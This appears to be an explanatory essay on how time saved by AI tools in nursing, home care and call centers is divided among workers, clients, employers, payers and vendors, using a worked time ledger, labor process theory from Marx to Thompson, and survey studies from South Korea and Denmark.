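# Who Captures AI Productivity Gains in Care and Service Work

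## What counts as a productivity gain in care and service work, and who can receive it

Labor productivity is the quantity of goods or services that workers produce per hour. In care and service work (nursing, medicine, home care, social work, customer support), employers have begun trying to raise it with artificial intelligence, often by shortening the tasks that surround conversations with patients, clients or customers. An AI scribe, for example, records a doctor's visit and drafts the note. A worker who used to spend ten minutes on a record may now spend six. The four minutes saved are freed time, meaning time in a shift that a tool makes unnecessary for its original task. Freed time is either put to another use or no longer paid for.

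Five parties can gain. The worker gains if the time saved brings rest, a shorter day at the same pay, or a higher wage. The client, the person served (such as a patient, a care-home resident, or a caller), gains through longer or more attentive contact, a shorter wait or, for those who pay for themselves, a lower price. The employer gains by serving more clients with the same payroll, or as many as before with a smaller one. The payer funds the service without receiving it, and may be an insurer, the US Medicare program, a local authority, or a bank that hires an outside firm to answer its phones. It gains through lower fees or more service for the same budget. The technology vendor gains through license fees, and possibly through what its software learns from skilled staff. *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), a paper from the Hamilton Project, a US economic policy group, recommends legal protection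 against such "expertise theft".

The roles overlap, since a public hospital system may be both employer and payer. People in the same role can also have different interests. An extra appointment helps the person who comes off the waiting list but not the clients already on the schedule.

A productivity figure alone does not show who receives the gain. Tholen and Westwood (2026), in *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem?*, call productivity growth zero-sum when the owners of capital keep the gains and positive-sum when workers share in them, and they argue that the outcome depends more on institutions than on the technology. They cite Economic Policy Institute figures showing that US productivity rose by 92.4% between 1979 and 2025, while hourly pay rose by 33.6%. However, averages for a whole economy cannot establish who gains on a particular hospital ward,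 and a division between owners and workers leaves out patients and insurers.

### Counting output when time is part of the service

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines labor productivity, in its *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook, as output divided by hours worked. Output is harder to measure than hours, and Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, explained why it is harder in some activities than in others. The buyer of an air conditioner does not care how much labor went into it, so a factory that makes the same machine in a tenth fewer hours has become more productive. In teaching or live music, the labor is "itself the end product". Five players need two and a half hours of labor to perform a half-hour horn quintet, and listeners would not value a faster performance that took only two.

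Much care work, like playing a quintet, is hard to do in less time. As Himmelweit (2013) puts it in *Care*, an hour's childcare takes an hour, which is why economists tend to measure such services by the time workers spend on them. People also see a high ratio of staff to children as the mark of a good childcare center. A center that doubled the number of children per worker would double its measured productivity but provide worse care.

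This is true of only part of the job. Himmelweit accepts that technology can speed up cooking or let fewer staff watch over people who may need help, and that the time saved can go to either better care or a faster, less personal service. Baumol also called his distinction a matter of degree. A call about a lost password is closer to the air conditioner, since most callers would rather finish in one minute than six.

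Statisticians partly avoid the problem. US national accountants estimate the output of government and many nonprofit bodies mainly from staff pay. This method tends to imply little or no productivity growth, so BLS leaves these bodies out of its business-sector figures. In England, the measure of publicly funded adult social care has not counted home-care hours since the 2014–15 financial year, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025). Where such counts are missing, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) assumes that output equals inputs, and it acknowledges that it cannot then detect a change in productivity. If software freed an hour a day for every home-care worker in England, the official figure would change only if clients reported better lives in the survey that ONS uses to adjust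 for quality.

In *What Care Produces*, Folbre objects to the whole approach. She argues that care produces human capabilities, such as health and education, and that market prices are a poor guide to their value. This describes well what a client may get from a longer visit, but it is less useful to a manager drawing up tomorrow's schedule, so visits and hours remain the working measure.

Baumol's argument has a second part, which economists now call the cost disease. If wages and output per hour in factories both rise by 2% a year, labor cost per machine stays flat. A home-care agency has to offer similar raises or lose its staff, but its visits take as long as ever, so its cost per visit also rises by 2% a year. Even if the agency wastes nothing, a visit costs 22% more after ten years and twice as much after 35.

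The evidence that the Baumol effect slows whole economies is modest. *Productivity growth in Europe* (2026), from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, found some of the patterns that Baumol described, particularly in prices. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project that AI will raise productivity most in knowledge-intensive services and least in manual work. They expect the resulting Baumol effect to stay small if buyers switch easily between sectors or if labor and capital can move freely. The first condition seems unlikely to hold for care, because someone who needs a nurse cannot use cheaper software instead. The economist Alex Imas draws a hopeful conclusion from the same mechanism in *What will be scarce?*, arguing that if a nurse's or therapist's presence is part of what people value, spending and jobs will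 move toward such work as other things get cheaper. However, the extra spending may not go to the nurses and therapists themselves.

### The time ledger

A working day in care includes both of Baumol's kinds of labor, which can be separated by counting minutes. Suppose a shift of *H* minutes has *n* clients, each of whom needs *a* minutes of contact and *b* minutes of paperwork. The remaining time, *s*, is slack, meaning paid time without assigned work, including breaks and pauses between clients.

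H = n(a + b) + s

Now an AI tool cuts the paperwork by d minutes per client and so frees n·d minutes. The employer can add k extra clients, each of whom takes a + b − d minutes. Contact can lengthen by e minutes for everyone. The worker can spend v minutes checking the AI's output. Slack can grow from s to s′, or the shift can shorten from H to H′. Whatever mixture results, it has to satisfy:

n·d = k(a + b − d) + (n + k)e + v + (s′ − s) + (H − H′)

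This is an identity, so it predicts nothing, but it does rule out counting the same minute twice. A hospital that promises its nurses more rest, its patients more attention and its finance director more appointments has to divide the same n·d minutes among all three.

In a hypothetical 480-minute shift, a worker sees 12 clients, spending 25 minutes with each and 10 minutes on each client's paperwork. This work fills 420 minutes, or 87.5% of the shift, and leaves 60 minutes of slack. A tool then cuts paperwork to 6 minutes per client, which frees 48 minutes, and the worker spends 5 minutes of the shift checking the tool's output.

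| | Clients | Contact | Paperwork | Checking | Slack | Working share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 12 | 300 | 120 | 0 | 60 | 87.5% |
| Tool, no extra clients | 12 | 300 | 72 | 5 | 103 | 78.5% |
| Tool, one extra client | 13 | 325 | 78 | 5 | 72 | 85% |
| Tool, two extra clients | 14 | 350 | 84 | 5 | 41 | 91.5% |
| No tool, one extra client | 13 | 325 | 130 | 0 | 25 | 94.8% |

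A worker who takes one extra client, at 31 minutes, still has more slack than without the tool. With two extra clients, slack falls to 41 minutes, which is less than without the tool. The break-even point is 43/31, or about 1.4 extra clients per shift. If each worker sees more clients, an employer may also need fewer staff. A unit that serves 84 people a day needs seven workers at 12 clients each and six at 14.

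The five-minute estimate for checking may be too low, since it allows only 23 seconds for each of the 13 notes. If the worker reads each note for two minutes instead, checking takes 26 minutes, slack drops to 51 minutes, and adding even one client makes the day fuller than it was originally. To take on one extra client without a fuller day, the worker can spend at most 17 minutes per shift on checking, or about 78 seconds a note.

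*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) argues for a "ledger view" of productivity over a "stopwatch view", which counts saved time as whatever the clock records. The ledger view compares two whole workflows up to the point where someone uses the result, and considers the time saved alongside the errors that slipped through. Some apparent savings only shift work from the writer of a note to whoever finds the mistake in it. Lijo's test divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task, which gives the longest an error can take to fix before the saving is lost. In the example, the tool saves about 3.6 minutes per note after checking. If it lets through one more faulty note in every hundred, it saves time overall only if a faulty note takes less than about six hours to put right. A wrong drug dose could do far more harm than six hours of lost work, and the client would bear most of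 it.

Lijo also models how much a sensible worker checks AI drafts. The worker stops when the errors they would catch in another minute no longer justify the time, and the chance that an error remains at that point does not depend on how many errors the drafts first contained. In this model, better software therefore shortens checking but does not reduce the rate of errors that reach clients until the drafts are good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not on people, so it remains a hypothesis for nurses and call-center agents.

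The gain in this ledger also has a ceiling. If software eliminated all paperwork, needed no checking, and left contact and slack unchanged, the worker could see 16.8 clients a shift instead of 12, a 40% rise. That is a large gain, but it happens only once, and if wages rose by 2% a year, as in Baumol's example, labor cost per client would return to its old level after about 17 years. Any further saving would require cutting contact or slack.

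### Efficiency and work intensification

The two cases with the tool differ in kind as well as in degree. A gain in efficiency means more output for the same effort, while work intensification means more effort per paid hour, through less slack, a faster pace or harder tasks. Output per hour does not distinguish them because BLS counts coffee breaks and travel between sites as hours worked, so a manager who replaces the coffee break with another client raises measured productivity. In the last row of the table, an employer who adds a thirteenth client without AI gets the same 8.3% rise in clients per hour as one who buys the tool and adds one client, but the worker has 25 minutes of slack instead of 72. How far managers can intensify work depends on their control over it, which is the subject of labor process theory (the study of how employers turn the hours they have bought into actual work,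 and how workers respond).

*It's Been a Hard Day's Night* (Green, 1999) separates the sources of output growth. A worker's performance depends on skill and effort, and an organization's output depends on its workers' performance and on how well managers organize them, so output can rise through any of these. Green found that in Britain, rises in effort went together with rises in productivity and with more self-reported stress. These are correlations, but they are reason enough not to attribute every productivity gain to technology. *Working Still Harder* (Green, Felstead and colleagues, 2022) found that work in Britain intensified further between 2001 and 2017, before generative AI reached most workplaces.

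In Green's scheme, effort depends on both the "porosity" of the working day, meaning the gaps in which body or mind can rest, and how hard a person works during the tasks themselves. The working share in the table measures only the gaps. Some tasks are much harder than others, and ten minutes of typing may be the closest a social worker gets to a rest between two distressed families. With one extra client, contact rises from 300 to 325 minutes while paperwork and checking together fall from 120 to 83. Slack grows by 12 minutes, but if a minute of contact takes more than about one and a half times the effort of a minute at the keyboard, the shift takes more total effort than before.

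The shift may also get longer. Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school describes an eight-month study at a 200-person US technology company, in which Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan found that employees with generative AI sped up, did a wider variety of work and spread it over more of the day, often on their own initiative. When hours grow, H − H′ in the ledger is negative. Most care aides and call-center agents have less say over their tasks than technology staff, so their work may not expand in the same way where a scheduler sets the day. The scheduler would have to assign any extra work.

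The ledger doesn't include money. Suppose the worker in the example earns $30 an hour, or $240 a shift. Labor cost per client is $20 at 12 clients and $17.14 at 14, a saving of $40 across the 14 clients. The vendor's license fee comes out of that $40, and the employer can keep the rest. A payer could claim the saving by cutting the fee per client, and under some payment rules the employer could not bill for the two additional clients at all. The worker could claim it as a raise to $35 an hour, which would bring labor cost per client back to $20.

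Wages also depend on which tasks the tool takes over. Imas summarizes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that automating the simpler parts of a job leaves more specialized work at higher pay for fewer people, while automating the harder parts opens the job to more people at lower pay. A scribe that writes routine notes and a system that makes difficult judgments could therefore save the same number of minutes but push wages in opposite directions.

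If the employer adds no clients and leaves the shift unchanged, the worker gains 43 minutes of slack, but labor cost per client stays at $20, so there is no saving to cover the vendor's fee. Unless the employer recovers the fee in some other way, such as through fewer resignations, it has a reason to fill the time.

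## Labor process theory: how managers turn paid hours into work

The time ledger lists every possible use of a freed minute but doesn't show who chooses among them. In most workplaces managers claim that choice, and labor process theory offers an explanation of why they want it. A nursing home that pays an aide for eight hours buys the aide's time. The contract fixes the wage but not how many residents the aide will wash, how patiently, or how long the aide will pause between them.

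Karl Marx built much of his account of capitalism on this gap. In *Capital* (1867) he distinguished labor power, the capacity to work, from labor, the work people actually do. Workers sell their labor power for an agreed period, and the employer then has to turn it into labor. Qin and Cheon (2026) explain in *Labor, Capital, and Machine* that, in Marx's scheme, workers spend part of the day producing value equal to their wages and the rest producing surplus value, which the employer keeps. Marx called the surplus gained by lengthening the day or raising the pace absolute surplus value. The surplus also grows when machinery makes the goods workers live on cheaper, because wages can then fall without workers consuming less. Marx called this relative surplus value.

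An employer who fills an aide's pauses with another client gains absolute surplus value. An AI scribe is harder to classify in Marx's terms. It does not make food or rent cheaper, and a private clinic that adopts it early has an advantage only until its competitors buy it too, a pattern Marx also described. Where clinics compete on price, there is reason to doubt that employers will keep the gain for long.

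Labor process theory can be used without Marx's theory of value. Thompson (2010), in *The Capitalist Labour Process*, notes that prominent Marxists in the field do not use the theory of value in their work, and that its defenders have not shown how it causes anything that happens in the labor process. A reader can set the theory of value aside and still accept the narrower point that wages buy time, while managers and workers settle on the job how much effort workers put in. Economists make a similar point when they call employment an incomplete contract.

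### Braverman and the separation of planning from doing

Modern labor process theory began with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman observed that employers can calculate in advance what a building or a machine will contribute to production, but when they buy labor time they get "an undefined quality and quantity" of work, which depends on the workers' state of mind, the conditions and the supervision. He concluded that employers would try to take control of the work process away from workers, mainly by separating conception (deciding what to do and how) from execution.

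He drew most of his evidence from Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management". Taylor wanted managers to reduce workers' accumulated knowledge to rules, move planning from the shop floor to an office, and give each worker a daily task with a prescribed method and time. He spent 26 years on metal-cutting experiments, ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, and condensed the results into a slide rule that his machinists had to follow instead of their own judgment. Taylor wrote that the system would reach its full potential only when cheaper, less skilled men ran almost all the machines.

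Taylor's best-known case shows how a firm and a worker divided one productivity gain. By his account, laborers at Bethlehem Steel had each loaded about 12½ tons of pig iron a day. A man he called Schmidt loaded 47½ tons while a supervisor with a watch told him when to lift, walk and rest, and his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day. Labor cost per ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9. At the old cost, the extra 35 tons would have added $3.22 to the daily wage bill. Schmidt received 70 cents of that, or 22%, and the company kept the rest.

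Workers soon lost even that share. Braverman reports Taylor's complaint that managers cut incentive rates as far as the labor market allowed, so men working at the new pace earned little more than the local going wage. Taylor also admitted that only about one man in eight could keep up. Historians have since argued that he embellished the story, so the figures are better evidence of what he considered a fair division than of what happened in the yard.

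Taylor applied the same thinking to the planners in the office. He wrote that managers should give them enough work to stay busy all the time and not let them "stand around" waiting for it. A clinic manager follows this advice by booking another patient into the minutes that a scribe has freed.

### Control, autonomy and consent

Braverman described workers mainly as losing their skills. Later researchers studied how workers responded and found that managers used several methods besides Taylor's.

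Andrew Friedman, in *Industry and Labour* (1977), contrasted two management strategies. Under direct control, managers supervise closely and leave workers almost no discretion. Under responsible autonomy, they give workers leeway and try to win their loyalty to the firm. Friedman later restated his main proposition in *Managerial Strategies, Activities, Techniques and Technology*, arguing that managers switch strategy in predictable ways as market conditions and worker resistance change. A hospital has reason to supervise nurses lightly when it cannot fill its vacancies, and it may tighten supervision when applicants are plentiful.

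In *Contested Terrain* (1979), Richard Edwards divided control into directing work, evaluating it and disciplining workers, and traced three forms it has taken. In simple control, an owner or supervisor does all three in person. In technical control, machinery sets the sequence and pace of work, as on an assembly line. In bureaucratic control, written rules, job grades and career ladders replace a supervisor's orders. According to a review in the magazine *Science for the People*, Edwards held that the older forms survive in the weaker sectors of the economy. Those sectors probably include many small care homes.

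These categories imply different fates for freed time. The last column of the table is an inference from the theory, not a finding.

| Control | How managers steer the work | Example | Likely fate of freed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A supervisor watches and gives orders | Small care home | The owner fills whatever idle time they notice |
| Technical | Software sets the sequence and pace | Call center that routes calls automatically | The next call fills it at once |
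| Bureaucratic | Rules and job grades define the workload | Hospital ward | Nurses keep it until managers rewrite the workload rule |
| Responsible autonomy | Managers rely on the worker's judgment | Senior doctor or social worker | The worker decides, within any targets |

Michael Burawoy asked why workers cooperate as much as they do. In 1974 he took a job in a Chicago machine shop that paid bonuses for output above 100% of a quota. He described the work in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), which *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (Minotakis, 2026) summarizes. Operators treated the quota as a game they called "making out". Some were satisfied with 125% of quota, while others were in a bad mood below 140%, the ceiling everyone recognized. Foremen helped them reach their targets, and workers disciplined colleagues who went over the ceiling. The game gave workers a sense of achievement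 and led them to accept its rules, including the employer's right to set quotas.

An operator in such a shop who could reach 140% of quota in six hours had good reason to spread the work over eight, since a higher figure might prompt managers to raise the quota. The workers' ceiling on output therefore protected slack that no contract gave them.

In *Manufacturing Consent*, an interview with Varela (2019), Burawoy later limited his own argument, saying that it had fitted a protected, unionized part of the economy and that this kind of workplace "more or less disappeared in the 1980s". Minotakis finds a version of the game among couriers who work through delivery apps. They try to guess how the software hands out orders and wait near popular restaurants. Unlike Burawoy's machinists, who knew the rules of their game, the couriers have to compete with each other to work out the rules of theirs.

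By the late 1980s the field had produced many case studies that pointed in different directions. Paul Thompson responded with what he called a core theory, which has four principles:

- What happens between employers and workers on the job deserves study in its own right.
- Competition forces firms to keep changing how they produce.
- The labor market alone cannot ensure that paid time becomes profitable work, so employers need some system of control.
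- The relation between employer and worker contains a "structured antagonism", although employers also depend on workers' cooperation and creativity.

Paul Edwards (not Richard Edwards) coined the phrase "structured antagonism". Edwards and Hodder (2022) say in *Conflict and control in the contemporary workplace* that people often misinterpret it. They distinguish the underlying conflict of interest from how people behave, so a friendly ward with a popular manager is not a counterexample. Thompson's second and third principles are the most relevant to AI. They imply that employers will look for a use for the time it frees, but not which use.

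### When a client is present

Unlike the parts a machinist makes, patients and callers have opinions about the worker's manner, and they may want something different from what the manager wants.

Arlie Hochschild called the work of managing one's feelings to produce the display an employer wants "emotional labor." In *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of flight attendants and bill collectors, she distinguished surface acting, such as putting on a smile, from deep acting, in which the worker tries to feel the warmth. As airlines gave each attendant more passengers, attendants could no longer act deeply for all of them. They smiled less broadly and dropped the smile sooner. Nursing visits can suffer in the same way. A nurse with two extra patients may still spend 25 minutes with each, and the records will show no loss even if the patients notice one.

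In *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993), a study of McDonald's and a door-to-door insurance company, Robin Leidner described a three-way relationship in which any two of worker, manager and customer could side against the third. Insurance agents, for example, welcomed scripts that helped them keep control of a reluctant customer. Marek Korczynski, writing mainly about call centers, argued that managers want both efficiency and the appearance that the customer comes first, and leave front-line staff to reconcile the two. For the staff, customers are a source of both pleasure and distress.

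Clients also disagree about how workers should use freed time. The client in the room may want the worker to stay another four minutes, while the client in the waiting room sides with the manager, who wants the worker to move on. Managers can use clients' ratings and complaints to supervise workers, which Thompson (2009) calls control through customers in *Labour Process Theory and Critical Management Studies*. He cites research on call centers that describes "an assembly line in the head", where workers keep the pace and required tone in mind between calls.

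Care work is also badly paid, and Paula England and Nancy Folbre gave several reasons why in *The Cost of Caring* (1999). Much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it, such as the future employers of well-taught children. Many clients are too poor or too ill to pay much themselves, and employers undervalue work that they associate with women. Some people also accept lower pay because they find the work rewarding. England, Michelle Budig and Folbre (2002) followed a panel of Americans from 1982 to 1993 and found that care jobs paid roughly 5 to 10% less than other jobs, after allowing for education, experience and stable differences between individuals. Nursing was an exception. This is good evidence of a penalty, but it does not show which of England and Folbre's reasons explain it.

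Folbre used the phrase "prisoners of love" for carers whose attachment to clients weakens their bargaining position. An aide who threatens to leave or strike is threatening people they care about. For the same reason, carers often make up for a lack of time by skipping a break or staying late. Suppose a carer works 30 unpaid minutes after each 480-minute shift to finish the notes, and a tool saves 43 minutes after checking. The first 30 minutes saved let the carer go home on time. Output per hour actually worked rises by 6%, but output per paid hour does not change, so an employer who looks only at the payroll will conclude that the tool has achieved little.

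### Generative AI and workers' knowledge

Taylor needed decades of experiments to move metal-cutting knowledge from machinists to managers. Software that learns from recorded work may do this much faster. *Real Subsumption and AI*, which draws on examples from Japanese manufacturing, argues that AI lets employers take workers' knowledge as data without resistance, and so removes the need for managers as go-betweens. Real subsumption is Marx's term for the stage at which employers remake the work itself, after first only taking over existing methods.

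Call centers provide a test of labor process theory outside the factory. Tholen and Westwood discuss a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised productivity most among novices and less-skilled agents. The assistant spread the best agents' methods to the others, which Tholen and Westwood argue erodes the scarcity on which the best agents' rewards depended. Braverman's argument would lead us to expect that erosion, but it is harder to reconcile with the novices becoming better at their jobs.

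*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy (2025)* reaches a similar result through a mathematical model. In one version, a worker needs time *t_c* to do a task unaided and *t_v* to check an AI answer. The AI can take on a share *r* of tasks, a fraction *b*(1 − *r*) of its answers are wrong, and the worker redoes those. The expected time per task is:

T = r·t_v + (1 − r)·t_c + b·r·(1 − r)·t_c

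The firm should adopt the AI only if *T* is less than *t_c*, which happens when *r* is greater than 1 − (*t_c* − *t_v*)/(*b*·*t_c*). If a task takes 10 minutes unaided and 2 minutes to check, and *b* is 1, the AI is worth using if it can handle more than 20% of tasks. At 80%, the average task takes 5.2 minutes.

In the model, the knowledge a firm should require of its workers is proportional to *T*, so in this example it falls by 48%. The employer can therefore gain by hiring people with less training at lower pay, even without adding clients. At first, these workers may pass more cases up to experts, so each expert can supervise fewer of them, but that number rises again as the AI improves further. On a ward, software could save aides time but leave the registered nurse with more questions to answer, offsetting part of the saving.

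This result describes an idealized firm, and licensing laws would stop a hospital from applying it to nurses as freely as a call center could apply it to agents. Some empirical evidence supports the result's general direction. Tholen and Westwood cite a 2022 study by Xue and colleagues, which found that AI adoption lowered skill requirements by automating tasks that had needed a college education.

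*From Producing to Validating (2026)* argues that freelancers face the same loss, and that it compounds. They learn mostly through paid work for clients, and generative AI changes which work clients offer. A freelancer who mainly checks AI output gets less practice at doing the work and has no employer to provide training. A junior doctor who edits drafted notes has colleagues and formal supervision, so the loss may be slower. It could still matter after some years, because the doctor has to know what a good note contains to check one.

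Some writers expect the largest effect to be on jobs. Liu, in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, draws on Marx and David Ricardo to argue that, under capitalism, technology will keep displacing workers and making employment less secure. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* is sympathetic but cautious about timing, granting that 1950s fears of mass unemployment from automation were mostly exaggerated at the time.

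### Three predictions about freed time

The theory is useful for studying AI in care and service work if it makes predictions that could prove false. Three predictions follow fairly directly from it.

Managers will fill freed time with more work where they can both see the time and reassign it. Call center managers can do both, because their software logs when each call ends, to the second, and another caller is often waiting. A home-care agency may know that an aide finishes notes four minutes sooner at each of 12 visits, but a new client needs about half an hour at once. The agency has to shorten every visit slot before it can use the 48 minutes saved. A fair test would compare workplaces with the same tool and payment rules but different scheduling software. The prediction is wrong if closely scheduled workers keep as much of the freed time as the others.

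Skilled workers will keep more of the time AI saves, because they are harder to replace and have more say over their schedules. Researchers would have to look beyond paid hours to find this gain, which might appear at home, since doctors often write notes in the evening. Pay also complicates the prediction, because a doctor who earns a fee for each visit may choose to fill the saved time with patients and gain money instead of rest. Braverman's argument adds that skilled workers' advantage should shrink as software takes over their skills. Thompson reports that in the 2001 UK Skills Survey, well before generative AI, workers' control over their tasks had fallen most sharply among technical and professional employees.

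Carers will spend some of the time a tool saves with clients, even when nobody tells them to. Longer contact with clients after the tool arrives would support this, provided management policy hasn't changed. If carers instead use the time for breaks, then attachment to clients matters less than Folbre supposed, or the carers were exhausted. Clients could also lose the extra time, because a manager who notices longer visits can shorten the slots.

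Pasquinelli (2026) writes in *Vectors for Workers* that firms have historically introduced automation where labor is expensive and workers resist strongly, while allowing that other factors matter. Saving 43 minutes a shift is worth $21.50 if the worker earns $30 an hour and $107.50 if the worker earns $150, so the same license fee is easier to justify for a physician than for an aide. Low pay in care may therefore delay both the tools and the fight over the time they save.

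### Objections and replies

Many critics reject Braverman's claim that work as a whole is becoming less skilled. Braverman had already accepted that office and technical jobs were growing and that some workers rose into them, but he argued that their advance hid a long decline for the majority. Carter similarly argues in *Defending Marx and Braverman* that employers change both how work is done and how workers are distributed among occupations. Looking at a single job is therefore not enough to judge the claim.

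Thompson gives up the general claim that firms must deskill work. He writes that there is "no imperative to deskilling", only one to make labor cheaper, which can also lead firms toward skilled workers and new products. He adds that employers now seek workers' emotional skills as well as the tacit knowledge that Taylor was after. This version of the theory is more accurate than Braverman's but predicts less. If a hospital could respond to AI by hiring either more or fewer registered nurses, the core theory alone can't predict which. A forecast has to come from the details of each case, such as whether nurses are scarce locally. *Labour process theory (2024)* defends this arrangement as a combination of fixed principles and flexible categories.

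Others object that managers want many things besides control. *The forces of production, lean production and management* questions Braverman's theory of management based on observations in 22 supplier factories, where managers had mixed aims and shared some interests with workers. The same is surely true in hospitals, where a nurse manager may want fewer errors and resignations as much as more patients per shift. Letting nurses keep their freed time could reduce both errors and resignations.

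Cohen's Marxist reply, *A Labour Process to Nowhere*, argues that later theorists focused on control when they should have focused on exploitation. In her view, control is a means to exploitation, so relaxed management is not evidence against the theory if the firm still takes the gain. This makes the theory easier to test by tracking who gets the money than by studying management style. A call center could drop its scripts, praise its agents' judgment and still keep the gain from handling 14% more calls with the same staff and pay.

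Workers also resist management. Thompson cites studies of call-center agents who did so through humor and other informal action, and he holds that control can never be complete because employers buy only workers' capacity to work. This counts against the claim in *Real Subsumption and AI* that employers can now take workers' knowledge without resistance. A social worker can decline to record a meeting or leave out the detail that makes a note useful. A nurse can spend longer checking a draft than the software company promised it would take, whether out of caution or to protect some slack, and an outsider could not easily tell which.

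The most serious objection to applying labor process theory to care work is that it neglects the economy outside the workplace. Thompson concedes that researchers in the field treated work as partly independent of the wider economy, and so became better at describing changes than at explaining them. This matters for care work because an employer gains from an extra visit only if someone pays for it. To bring markets back in, Thompson discusses the idea of "circuits of capital", which follows money from the hiring of workers through production to the sale of the product. He also considers research on supply chains, but finds that it studies relations between firms and largely ignores the workers.

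Tholen and Westwood take the objection further. They agree with labor process theorists that firms use technology to cheapen and control work, but they do not see the employer's capture of the gain as inherent to capitalism. They argue that unions, bargaining and public policy can turn zero-sum growth into positive-sum growth. British productivity grew by an average of 3.7% a year between 1946 and 1974, and they argue that strong unions and full-employment policies helped workers share in that growth. Many employers used Taylor's methods throughout this period. They also cite Warner and Xu (2021), who found that returns to labor in US counties were highest in states with stronger unions and lowest where corporate lobbying was most common. This is a correlation, and prosperous places may support both good wages and strong unions.

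Labor process theory fits public services least well. Braverman defined the employer as someone who hires workers in order to enlarge a sum of capital, but a county social work department does not hire for that purpose. Its managers still buy time by the hour, and Thompson notes that audits and targets increasingly govern public-sector professionals. The theory's argument about control therefore still applies, but its argument about profit does not. If software saves each social worker an hour a day and the county responds by not filling vacant posts, the saving goes to the county's budget. Taxpayers may gain, or the county may spend the money on roads, and labor process theory does little to explain which of these happens.

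## Where saved time goes, according to workers

Researchers have asked workers in South Korea, Denmark and the United States what happens to the time AI saves, and the answers conflict. Korean workers seem to have rested, Danish workers expected to turn to other tasks, and staff at a US technology company ended up with more work. All three studies were about general-purpose generative AI, such as chatbots, rather than tools built for care.

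### South Korea: less work, same output

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers from all major occupation groups online for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. They asked workers for their total weekly hours and for the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Workers then chose their main tasks from a list and estimated how AI had changed the weekly time each task took. They were also asked to give their current output volume, taking the volume before AI as 100.

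In the week before the survey, 37.4% of workers had used generative AI on the job. These users reported saving 3.8% of their working time on average, or about 18 minutes in eight hours. About half of them saved little or nothing, a small group saved more than 20%, and some took longer than before.

Workers who had saved a lot of time were no more likely to report higher output than workers who had saved a little. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that users mainly took the gain as on-the-job leisure, or slack, and estimate that its share of users' time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points. They suggest that many salaried workers have fixed output targets and little reason to exceed them. Burawoy's machinists behaved much the same way once they reached their ceiling.

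Users also seemed to like having the time. On a scale from −5 to +5, saving an extra 10% of working time was associated with a 0.39-point larger rise in job satisfaction, compared with 0.07 points for an extra 10% of output.

The evidence that workers spent the saved time resting is weaker than it first looks. The 1.3-point rise in leisure is about a third of the 3.8% saving, so if the two figures have the same base, most of the saved time went elsewhere. Suh and Oh say that some of it moved to other tasks. Workers also had to guess both their time savings and their output, and random errors in those guesses weaken any correlation between the two.

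For care work, the bigger problem is that the output question counts only volume. A nurse who spent ten saved minutes sitting with a frightened patient would answer 100, meaning unchanged output, and so would a nurse who spent them in the break room. The answer doesn't show whether the client or the worker gained the time.

Service and manual workers were among those who saved the least time. Suh and Oh put the saving at about 2.8% for professionals and 1.9% for administrative staff, the two groups that saved the most. Both figures are below the 3.8% average for all users, which is impossible if all three have the same base, so they are more useful for ranking the groups than for measuring how much time each saved.

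Of 156 tasks that at least 30 people reported, 140 took less time with AI. Problem-solving and data analysis showed the largest saving, at 11.8%. Ten tasks took longer, mainly those involving physical coordination or customer complaints. Suh and Oh suggest that AI can hinder work that depends on being present or judging a particular situation. Complaints are a large part of some call-center jobs, so an average saving for "customer service" may hide calls that got longer.

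### Denmark: other tasks, and no visible change in pay

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) studied 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including customer support and teaching. The researchers invited 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2024, and about 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces completed it. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly employment records, so the study did not rely on workers' own reports of their pay and hours.

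Users estimated that chatbots saved them 3.0% of their working hours, close to the Korean figure. The survey then listed four uses for saved time, and workers could choose more than one. The percentages below cover only users who saved some time.

| Occupation | Hours saved, all users | More of the same tasks | Other tasks | More breaks | More leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 3.0% | 37.1% | 77.6% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
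| Teachers | 0.7% | 15.2% | 84.5% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| All 11 occupations | 3.0% | 29.4% | 84.7% | 7.2% | 5.8% |

The questionnaire asked what workers "expect" to do if AI saves time on a task, so the 85% who chose other tasks were stating an intention, although Humlum and Vestergaard describe these answers as what workers do with their saved time. Who would benefit is also unclear, because a teacher's "other tasks" might be helping a struggling pupil or doing more paperwork.

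Labor process theory predicts that managers will fill saved time with new work fastest where software lets them see it. Consistent with this, customer-support workers were the most likely of the 11 groups to expect more of the same tasks. But they were also more likely than average to expect extra breaks, which does not fit the theory. Neither difference is large, and the survey did not measure how closely managers scheduled people's work.

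Some of the saved time went to work that AI had created. In workplaces that did not promote chatbots, 12% of users said the tools had added to their workload. Where employers did promote them, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks. Reviewing AI output and checking that its use followed the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new AI-related work, mostly dealing with students' use of AI.

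Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the earnings of AI users and similar non-users changed after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Users earned about 9% more where employers encouraged AI and 4% more elsewhere, but these gaps existed before the launch. Two years later, the estimated effect of AI on earnings was close to zero, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. This held even for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Recorded hours did not change either, so there is no sign of shorter paid days. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said that AI had not affected their pay.

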